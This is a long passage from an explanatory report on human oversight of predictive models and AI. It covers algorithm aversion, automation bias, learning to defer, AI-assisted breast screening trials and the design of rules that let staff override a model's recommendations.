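Some physicians now argue that supervision may make AI less accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes an article by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors with AI in five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. They note that most of the studies used models that are now outdated, so current AI may be further ahead. But nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients, where a doctor can't notice anything the case description leaves out. Two of the four authors have commercial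 interests in autonomous care.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Someone who uses an unfamiliar AI for half an hour may not learn when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this makes the results of many experiments too pessimistic. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

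Average synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Participants who see the right answer after an explanation can learn which kinds of explanation to distrust. If they don't see the right answer, a persuasive explanation may only make them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

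This evidence is tentative. Across all the studies, the estimated benefit of feedback was 0.34, but the data were compatible with no benefit. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 effect sizes, and those data were compatible with a loss. None of the 74 studies had assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change, but they accept that only experiments that vary feedback directly can establish whether it helps.

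Learning could also reduce the losses without producing synergy. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had useful signals about its reliability. But someone who follows the AI every time can only match it. To beat it, the person has to learn to recognize its wrong recommendations, and this is harder when the AI seldom errs because there are few mistakes to learn from.

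Experiments without feedback may also be more realistic than the criticism implies, since bail judges and hiring managers get little feedback on the people they detain or reject. An experiment that reveals the right answer after every case would probably overstate how well people in such jobs use AI at work. It would be a fairer test for the car parts buyers, who could see whether a product sold.

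## Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

People can learn when to trust a model by seeing how its predictions turn out, but this can also put them off a model that predicts better than they do. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, automation bias, is accepting a machine's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion leads to too many overrides and automation bias to too few, but the same person can make both errors.

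### Losing confidence after seeing a model err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to a model's mistakes. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores, interview quality and work experience to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made its predictions from the same facts.

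In a practice stage, some participants made 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. Others saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in a round of ten, which paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

Among participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, so the model was the better choice. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

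The result was the same when participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, although their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those shown both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

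Participants were partly right to lose confidence in the model. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and the participants about 2. But they were wrong to prefer their own forecasts, which were even less accurate. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

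Participants who made forecasts about the business students also thought people were better than the model at detecting exceptions. That would be a good reason to prefer a person in a broken-leg case, but these participants had no facts that the model lacked.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave participants identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off, and could then change their guess. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

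weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. On average, participants gave advice this much weight when it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 when it came from other people. They also gave an algorithm more weight when predicting the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. When the researchers asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, the academics on average expected people to favor human advice.

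The two sets of experiments differ in what participants had seen and what they were comparing. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most were comparing it with other people. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants mostly had to choose between a model and themselves. To test how much the comparison mattered, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone the model's record. They found that 88 percent of participants chose the model over another participant's estimate, but only 66 percent chose it over their own.

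These results are compatible because people are often willing to use an algorithm at first, but less willing when the alternative is their own judgment, and even less willing after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. People who override a model at work are usually comparing it with their own judgment and have often seen it fail, so their situation is closer to the experiments that found aversion. But in jobs where outcomes take years to appear, staff may never see the model's mistakes.

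People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still show algorithm aversion, by giving the algorithm's advice much less weight than its accuracy warrants. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm based on 314 people's guesses, and others that it came from one randomly chosen person. The first group gave the advice a weight of only 0.34, although an average of 314 guesses is so much more reliable than one guess that they should have adopted it almost completely. The second group gave it a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been right.

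Professionals may be harder to persuade. Seventy people who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts of three business and political events were less accurate than those of the general public, who gave it more weight. Three events are too few to conclude much about how ignoring advice affects accuracy, especially since the advice about one of them was badly wrong.

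### Attitudes to AI in general

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies covering 82,078 participants. People favored AI (Cohen's d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred a human (d = −0.50). People tend to favor AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025).

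These averages are a poor guide to any single workplace. Even where people should favor AI, and with eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80 percent of new results would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would find a preference for humans.

Preferring AI is also different from relying on it. Many of the studies asked about attitudes, such as whether people trusted a decision or thought it fair, and the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behavior. A doctor may say she distrusts a diagnostic model but accept its answer when she is busy. A job applicant who wants a human interviewer isn't necessarily making a mistake, since he may care about more than accuracy.

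Attitudes are also changing. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analyzed two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion of −0.21. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies, and in the most recent years it was close to zero for some responses, such as judgments of how well AI performs. Organizations should therefore be wary of assuming that staff will resist a model because people in older experiments did. But a friendlier attitude to AI in general doesn't show that people have become more forgiving after seeing it make mistakes.

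### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts a diagnosis that the patient's test results contradict. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a fracture that the software failed to mark. The right to override does little to prevent errors of omission, because the radiologist has no recommendation to disagree with.

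*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of errors of commission. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

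Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If reasoning scores were unaffected in the three cases without errors, they must have fallen by about 28 points in the other three. The average may also understate the effect on physicians who read the advice, since only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

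However, automation bias may not explain the whole loss. A physician who noticed all three errors would still have had to solve those cases without help, while physicians in the other group had good advice on them. Both groups had access to AI, so the researchers would have needed a third group without it to separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. Still, the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to flawed advice.

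### What an override rate hides

People who give a model too little weight can still accept its mistakes. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI's predictions too little weight on average, yet its uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

A manager who looks only at how often staff override a model cannot tell how often they ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Suppose a model chooses between two treatments for 100 patients and is right for 80 of them. Two nurses each override it 12 times.

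| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 92 |

Nurse A rejected 10 good recommendations and accepted 18 bad ones. Her patients would have done better if she had accepted every recommendation, because the model alone was right 80 times. Nurse B had the same override rate but caught more than half of the model's errors without adding any.

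A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that staff trust the model or that they are supervising it well. They may be following it to avoid blame, as Albright's study of bail judges suggests, or they may not be checking its recommendations at all. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. To detect this, a manager needs to know how often staff accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

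### Letting people adjust a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could change its forecasts slightly. The figures here come from an earlier draft, which has four experiments rather than the final version's three. In the main task, participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and had to choose between using it and relying entirely on their own forecasts.

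The table shows how many people chose the model in the first three experiments. The last column compares each group's accuracy with that of the group that could not change the forecasts. This comparison includes people who rejected the model.

| Task | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | Better |
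| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Better |
| Airline passengers, online | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 5 ranks on each forecast | 75% | Slightly better, possibly by chance |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 77% | No better |
| Test scores, online | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% | Better |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% | Better |
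| | Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% | Better |

People seemed to want some control but to care little about how much. Those who could move a forecast by only two percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could move it by ten. On average, the two-percentile group moved forecasts by less than the limit.

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts usually improved accuracy because more people then used the model, even though their changes often made its forecasts worse. Suppose the model is off by 18 percentiles on average and people working alone are off by 24. If 47 percent of people choose the model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.47 × 18 + 0.53 × 24, about 21.2. If the option to adjust raises the share using the model to 71 percent but adds half a percentile to the model's error, the average error falls to 0.71 × 18.5 + 0.29 × 24, about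 20.1. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the average error would be 18.

In the fourth experiment, some participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them by up to ten percentiles or as much as they liked. Those who couldn't adjust the predictions had the smallest errors, significantly smaller than those of participants with complete freedom, but they were less satisfied. When participants chose a method for a second round, only 12 percent of those who had been unable to adjust the predictions relied on the model alone, compared with 30 percent of those who had been able to.

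Allowing small adjustments therefore made people more willing to use the model, and it improved accuracy when they would otherwise have rejected it. The experiments give no reason to expect the adjusted forecasts to be more accurate than the model's own. Participants had no private information, and because they could change a forecast by at most two percentiles, someone who knew about a broken leg could hardly have used that knowledge.

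### Other remedies

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, reducing aversion by 0.55 standard deviations. Capogrosso and colleagues also consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful and to describe the task in more objective terms.

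These figures measure acceptance, not accuracy. Greater acceptance would usually help if the model is better than the person, but neither approach helps people identify which recommendations are wrong. Hearing that her colleagues find the model useful might stop Nurse A from overriding some of the ten good recommendations, but it wouldn't help her notice the 18 bad ones, and it might lead her to accept the two she had caught.

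Another possible remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the model's answer, so that it doesn't become their starting point. There is little evidence that this improves accuracy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who judged first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

Starting from the model's answer can help when the model is the better forecaster. In the laboratory experiment on test scores, participants who saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as they liked gave final forecasts that differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average. None of them had an average error above 28 percentiles, whereas very large errors were much more common among people who had rejected the model. Having doctors answer before they see the model's advice is still useful for measurement, because a hospital can then count how often the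 advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often a doctor kept a wrong answer after seeing a right one.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw the AI's probabilities and were still misled by its uncertain predictions. In principle, showing uncertainty could address both errors, because people could rely on high-confidence predictions and look more closely at the rest. It should therefore have helped the radiologists most with the predictions that misled them.

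Lee and colleagues studied whether uncertainty that people can't see affects their decisions, using a selective American university that received 19,545 applications. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant from 1 to 10 by predicted chance of admission. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, with no indication that another model might disagree.

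When the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher if officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little on which score they saw. But the experiment cannot rule out an effect that applicants would care about. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 points, and only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase that large would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

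The result also does not show that the officers used the scores well. Lee and colleagues infer that the scores influenced decisions because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. However, the models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions, so admission rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it. Officers who ignored the scores could have produced the same results as officers who weighed them against the essays and recommendation letters. The experiment did not measure accuracy, because admissions officers weigh several aims and no outcome shows which decisions were correct.

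## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a model

In most of these studies, people saw a model's recommendation and then decided how much weight to give it. Other arrangements don't leave that choice to staff, who can instead supply a rating for the model to use, make a forecast that a computer averages with the model's, or handle only the cases the model passes on. These arrangements differ in the data they need, the staff time they take and the ways they go wrong.

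### The person's rating becomes an input

In a 1966 review of 45 studies, *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, the psychologist Jack Sawyer classified predictions by their methods of collecting and combining information. The best predictions generally came from formulas that used both test scores and clinicians' impressions. Sawyer concluded that clinicians could contribute most by recording their observations in a form that a formula can use.

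A triage nurse might rate how ill each patient looks from 1 to 5 before seeing the risk score. Once the hospital knows how a few hundred patients fared, it can refit the score with the rating as an extra input. If the rating doesn't improve the predictions, its weight will be close to zero, and the hospital can stop collecting it.

In *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement*, Parry, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler version that did not involve refitting a formula. The study took place at six medical practices in an English city. A computer flagged 3,968 of 31,392 patients because they had at least one of seven risk factors, such as frailty or repeated hospital admissions. Doctors then marked 518 of them as a concern. Within 30 days, 168 per 1,000 of the patients the doctors marked had died or needed urgent care, compared with 53 per 1,000 of the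 other flagged patients.

The doctors' ratings clearly separated patients whom the computer had treated alike. But the patients they marked were ten years older on average and had more risk factors, so a formula using age and the number of risk factors might have found many of the same people. The AUC for the whole population rose only from 0.610 to 0.614, largely because the computer had not flagged two-thirds of the patients who went on to have an event, so the doctors never rated them.

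Adding a person's rating to a model can also improve its predictions very little. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* examined 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The researchers used the nine facts in a standard risk score to sort patients into seven risk groups, then added the doctor's decision to admit or discharge as an input. On patients held back for testing, the average squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding clinicians' hunches likewise did not improve Pontén and colleagues' random forest.

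Even a useful rating is a poor way to report a decisive fact (a "broken leg"), because the formula weights the nurse's rating by how useful it has been on average. A 5 based on such a fact counts no more than any other 5. A hospital that uses ratings may therefore still want to let staff stop a case.

### Averaging two predictions

An organization with too few past cases to estimate how much weight each prediction should get can average the person's prediction and the model's. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied five business forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales of catalog clothing. In every task, a combination of the manager's and the model's forecasts was more accurate than either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two forecasts. Blattberg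 and Hoch suggested equal weights as a rule of thumb.

Averaging a manager's forecast with a model's helps when their errors partly cancel. If the model's forecast is 10 units too high and the manager's is 6 too low, the average is 2 too high. If both are too high, the average lies between them and is less accurate than the better one.

Suppose neither forecast tends to be too high or too low overall. Let m be the standard deviation of the model's errors, p that of the person's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. The errors of the average then have a variance of

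(m² + p² + 2ρmp) / 4

The table gives the standard deviation of the average's errors when the model's is 10.

| Person's errors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 14.3 |

Averaging a person's prediction with that of a slightly more accurate model improves on the model alone if their errors are fairly independent, but does worse if they tend to err together. In general, the average beats a more accurate model only if p² + 2ρmp is less than 3m², where p and m are the typical sizes of the person's and the model's errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the person's can be up to 1.73 times as large as the model's. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 1.11 times.

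People who work from the same file as the model are likely to make similar errors, so they have to be nearly as accurate as the model to help. Someone who has information the model lacks can be less accurate and still help.

A company with enough past cases can use them to estimate the best weights instead of weighting the person and the model equally. For the person in the table whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.3 with the model's, the best weight on the person's forecast is about 0.11. The combined errors then have a standard deviation of 9.8, compared with 10 for the model alone. That improvement would hardly justify paying someone to forecast every product. Fixed weights also work badly in broken-leg cases. In the professor's case, the average still predicted that he would go to the movies.

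### The model passes some cases to a person

A model can decide some cases and leave the rest to a person. In a method called learning to defer, the model learns from past data which cases to pass on. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) proposed training a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which assigns each case to either the classifier or the expert. Training requires examples of the expert's decisions as well as the correct answers.

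*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains that the ideal rule is to give a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Giving the expert the cases where the model is unsure is simpler, but it ignores how likely the expert is to be right. For example, a model might have a 60 percent chance of being right about a blurred scan, and a radiologist a 55 percent chance. On a clearer scan, the model might have a 90 percent chance, and the radiologist a 97 percent chance because she knows about an earlier operation. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would give the radiologist the blurred scan and leave the clearer one to the model, which is the wrong choice in both cases.

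People may add useful information even when several models agree. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared how well three radiologists and eight leading models detected a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. All eight models predicted a collapse on 148 of the X-rays. A rule that sent radiologists only the cases where models disagreed would have left these out. But the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the patients in this group who had no collapse.

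However, the radiologists also missed collapses that the models caught. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the models were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. They had noticed something the models had not. But giving them these cases would have improved the decisions only if a false alarm was at least about as harmful as a missed collapse. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so doctors who had also met the patients might have done better.

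An organization can also choose whole groups of cases to leave to people. For each of seven risk groups of emergency patients, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctors decide, which gives 2,187 (3⁷) possible rules. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* describes two of them.

| Who decides | Decisions automated | Admitted, of those who needed it | Admitted, of those who did not |
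|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, for every patient | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors, except for the highest-risk group | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors, for one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The rule that automates 86 percent of decisions would prevent many needless admissions, but clinical guidelines call for catching at least 99 percent of the patients who need care. The researchers also chose the most attractive rules and calculated these figures using data from the same 724 patients, so some of the rules' success is probably due to luck.

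A rule for which cases a model should pass to an expert can become outdated within a morning, because the expert's accuracy can change. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy women early in the morning but only 72 percent later in the morning. They designed a program that tracks the expert's recent record and adjusts which cases to pass on. It did better than ordinary learning to defer, but the experts in the tests were simulated. To use it, a hospital would also need to find out quickly whether recent diagnoses were right.

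If the model hands a case to a person without its prediction, the person can't count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did. Dividing the work was also associated with larger gains in Vaccaro and colleagues' exploratory analysis. The main weakness is that nobody reviews the cases the model handles, so an unusual fact that makes its prediction wrong (a "broken leg") goes unnoticed.

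### Separate readers and a third opinion

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, other readers arbitrate. An AI can replace the second reader, in which case the first reader judges the mammogram without seeing the AI's answer.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared ways of reading mammograms on the same women. One radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer. Both results were compatible with no difference.

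In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader's decision with an AI's in the records of 45,602 women from two London centers, and had 22 readers arbitrate. Readings by people fell by half, but arbitrations rose by 53 percent. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total time people spend falls by about 40 percent. The reader and the AI together caught 49.2 percent of cancers, compared with 48.0 percent for two readers. Both percentages are low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later.

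The first reader or the AI had recalled nearly 12 percent of the women without cancer, and arbitration cut that to about 3 percent, sparing roughly 3,900 women needless tests. The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, but not all of these decisions were clear mistakes. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had pointed to the wrong place. Screening had also missed 80 of the 93 cancers at the time, and an earlier recall might not have found them.

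Arbitrators can work quickly when they have information that the AI lacks. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study, the AI served as an extra reader and flagged 1,345 women for another look. Senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. The readers dismissed more than half of the flagged cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. But arbitration cannot help when the person and the AI both miss a cancer, because there is no disagreement to settle.

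The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI sorted mammograms by risk and helped radiologists detect cancers, but it did not act as a separate reader. One radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

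Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for 105,915 women. The figures for cancers found at screening and for workload come from *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
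| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that it saves lives. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and the difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure how often this happened. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

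MASAI's gain in detection is also larger than usual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million screenings and found that arrangements with AI detected about as many cancers as two readers. EDITH, a British trial much larger than MASAI, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

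### The model decides and a person may override

Letting a model decide unless someone objects usually takes less time than having a person also judge each case in full, though someone still has to look closely enough to notice exceptions. This approach suits situations where the model is usually right and a person occasionally knows something decisive, and it depends heavily on the conditions under which people may override the model. Before allowing overrides, an organization can test whether its staff have any information that the model lacks.

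A person can have useful information and still predict worse than the model, so comparing their accuracy won't show whether the person has useful information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) found both to be true of doctors deciding whether to admit emergency patients with bleeding. Their decisions were right for 55 percent of patients, while admitting everyone above a cut-off of 7 on the standard risk score would have been right for 79 percent. The doctors were trying not to miss anyone, and they admitted 99 percent of the patients who needed it. The score with that cut-off would have admitted only 73 percent of them.

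The test asks whether the doctors' decisions still predict the outcome among patients who look the same to the model:

1. Find pairs of patients with the same values for all nine facts in the score.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions, then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Compare the results with the doctors' actual errors. If their decisions reflected only the nine facts and noise, the swaps would make no difference on average. If the swaps nearly always add errors, the doctors must have used something else.

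Among 1,000 pairs of matching patients, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have left the number of errors unchanged in 956, because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and discharged the one who didn't. They had done the reverse in only two pairs. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the other 44 pairs should have split about evenly.

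This is strong evidence that the doctors had information beyond the nine facts, but it doesn't show that they should override the score. The information may be something the hospital could record but the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. And using the doctors' decisions for every patient had brought no significant gain in accuracy.

The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Patients counted as needing admission if, for example, they received urgent treatment in the hospital, and being there may have made that treatment more likely. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment.

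Failing to find extra information is less conclusive than finding it, because there may be too few matching pairs to detect it. With images or long texts, almost no two cases match. An organization can instead pair cases that received the same score from its model. This comparison shows whether staff add anything to that model, but not whether a better model could find the same information without them.

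### Matching the arrangement to the job

An organization can combine these arrangements, for example by adding a nurse's rating to a risk score and still letting staff stop a case. It may not need any of the arrangements if the model is clearly better and staff have no information the model lacks. The table lists the conditions that best suit each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who is better overall | Private information | Can staff record it? | Human time |
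|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's rating becomes an input | Usually the model | Useful in many cases | Yes, as a fact or rating | A short rating for every case |
| Average of two predictions | About equal, with different errors | Helpful, because it makes errors less alike | Only as part of an overall forecast | A full forecast for every case |
| Model passes some cases on | Each is better at a group that the organization can identify | Concentrated in the cases passed on | Not necessarily | Full attention to some cases, none to the rest |
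| Separate judgments and a third reader | About equal, with different errors | Helpful but not essential | Not necessarily | A full judgment for every case, plus arbitration |
| Model decides, person may override | The model | Rare but decisive | No, or not yet | Enough to notice an exception |

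## Writing an override rule and checking that it works

An organization that lets a model decide unless someone objects has to settle who may object, on what grounds and with what checks. Researchers usually study these choices together, so a bad result rarely shows which one was at fault. The evidence on most of them is therefore indirect, and an organization has to plan from the start to test its own rule.

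### Who may override, and what they may do

People can improve on a model only if they have relevant information, such as the family records that call workers in Allegheny County could look up. Access to facts the model lacks is therefore a better qualification for overriding it than rank.

People who are formally allowed to override a recommendation may also be unable to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a staff paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. The category affected how much help a job seeker got. Advisers could change it, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

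Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether staff may only stop a recommendation or may also replace it. Stopping a recommendation can be worthwhile even when the chance that it is wrong is much too low to justify replacing it, which is a reason to grant the right to stop more freely. No trial seems to have compared a rule that allows only stops with one that also allows replacements. Such a trial would have to measure the losses caused by delays and check whether the colleague who reviews a stopped case judges it independently, because a reviewer who simply confirms the first person's view lets that person replace the recommendation after a delay.

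### Which reasons count

A list of permitted grounds for an override is easy to enforce, but a bad entry does damage every time someone uses it, as the US federal courts' entry for sex offenses did. If the rule leaves the grounds open, staff can count facts the score already includes, as federal officers often did in their discretionary overrides.

An organization can instead allow an override based on any fact that resembles a broken leg, meaning that the model does not use it, a second person can confirm it, and its effect is known. Staff need a list of the model's inputs to apply this test. The list is easy to provide, though no study seems to have measured whether it reduces double counting.

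The strongest evidence supports restricting overrides by type of case. In the car parts experiment, allowing overrides only for new products would have kept the profitable overrides and avoided the costly ones. The experiment covered only one retailer, so other organizations would have to work out for themselves which types of case should allow overrides.

### Written reasons and second approval

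Federal probation officers had to write down their reasons for discretionary overrides and get a supervisor's approval, but the overrides still made the predictions slightly worse. Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, considers both requirements plausible safeguards that still need evaluation. The probation record shows that they are not enough, but it doesn't show whether they help, because nobody compared these officers with others who faced neither requirement.

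Requiring a written reason for each override discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, because writing takes effort. A tired employee will accept a recommendation with one click rather than write a paragraph to override it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, and an organization could ask for a short reason in a random sample of both. The clearest benefit of keeping these records is that the organization can later check which reasons were good.

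According to the EDPS, a second approval can be sequential or parallel. In the sequential form, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel form, both judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. The parallel form takes more time, but in the sequential form, a supervisor who already knows that the officer wants "high" starts from that conclusion. The closest evidence comes from breast screening, where some readers settled disagreements between a colleague and an AI. They spared many women needless tests but dismissed some warnings about women who had cancer or later developed it. This supports taking a second look at disagreements, but doesn't show which form is better.

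### Limits on size and number

Allowing only small adjustments can make people more willing to use a model, but it also stops them from responding to a broken leg, a rare and decisive fact that the model leaves out. Large adjustments to sales forecasts tended to help most, so a company whose staff already accept the model might do better to set a minimum adjustment size than a maximum, though apparently nobody has tried this.

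A limit on the number of overrides works only if people know which of their reasons are best. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, someone caught 15 broken legs but also made 49 careless overrides, for a net loss of 14 correct decisions. If she may make only 32 of those 64 overrides and picks them at random, the net loss halves to seven. If she keeps all 15 good ones and 17 careless ones, she gains 15 correct decisions and loses about 10, because each careless override loses 0.6 correct decisions on average. That leaves a net gain of about five.

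In their paper on homelessness services, Pokharel and colleagues work out how someone should spend a fixed budget of overrides. A caseworker has K overrides to use over T decisions. At each decision she sees how much an override would improve the outcome, Δ, and either uses one or saves it. Suppose τ decisions remain, including the current one, and she has k overrides left. She should override only if

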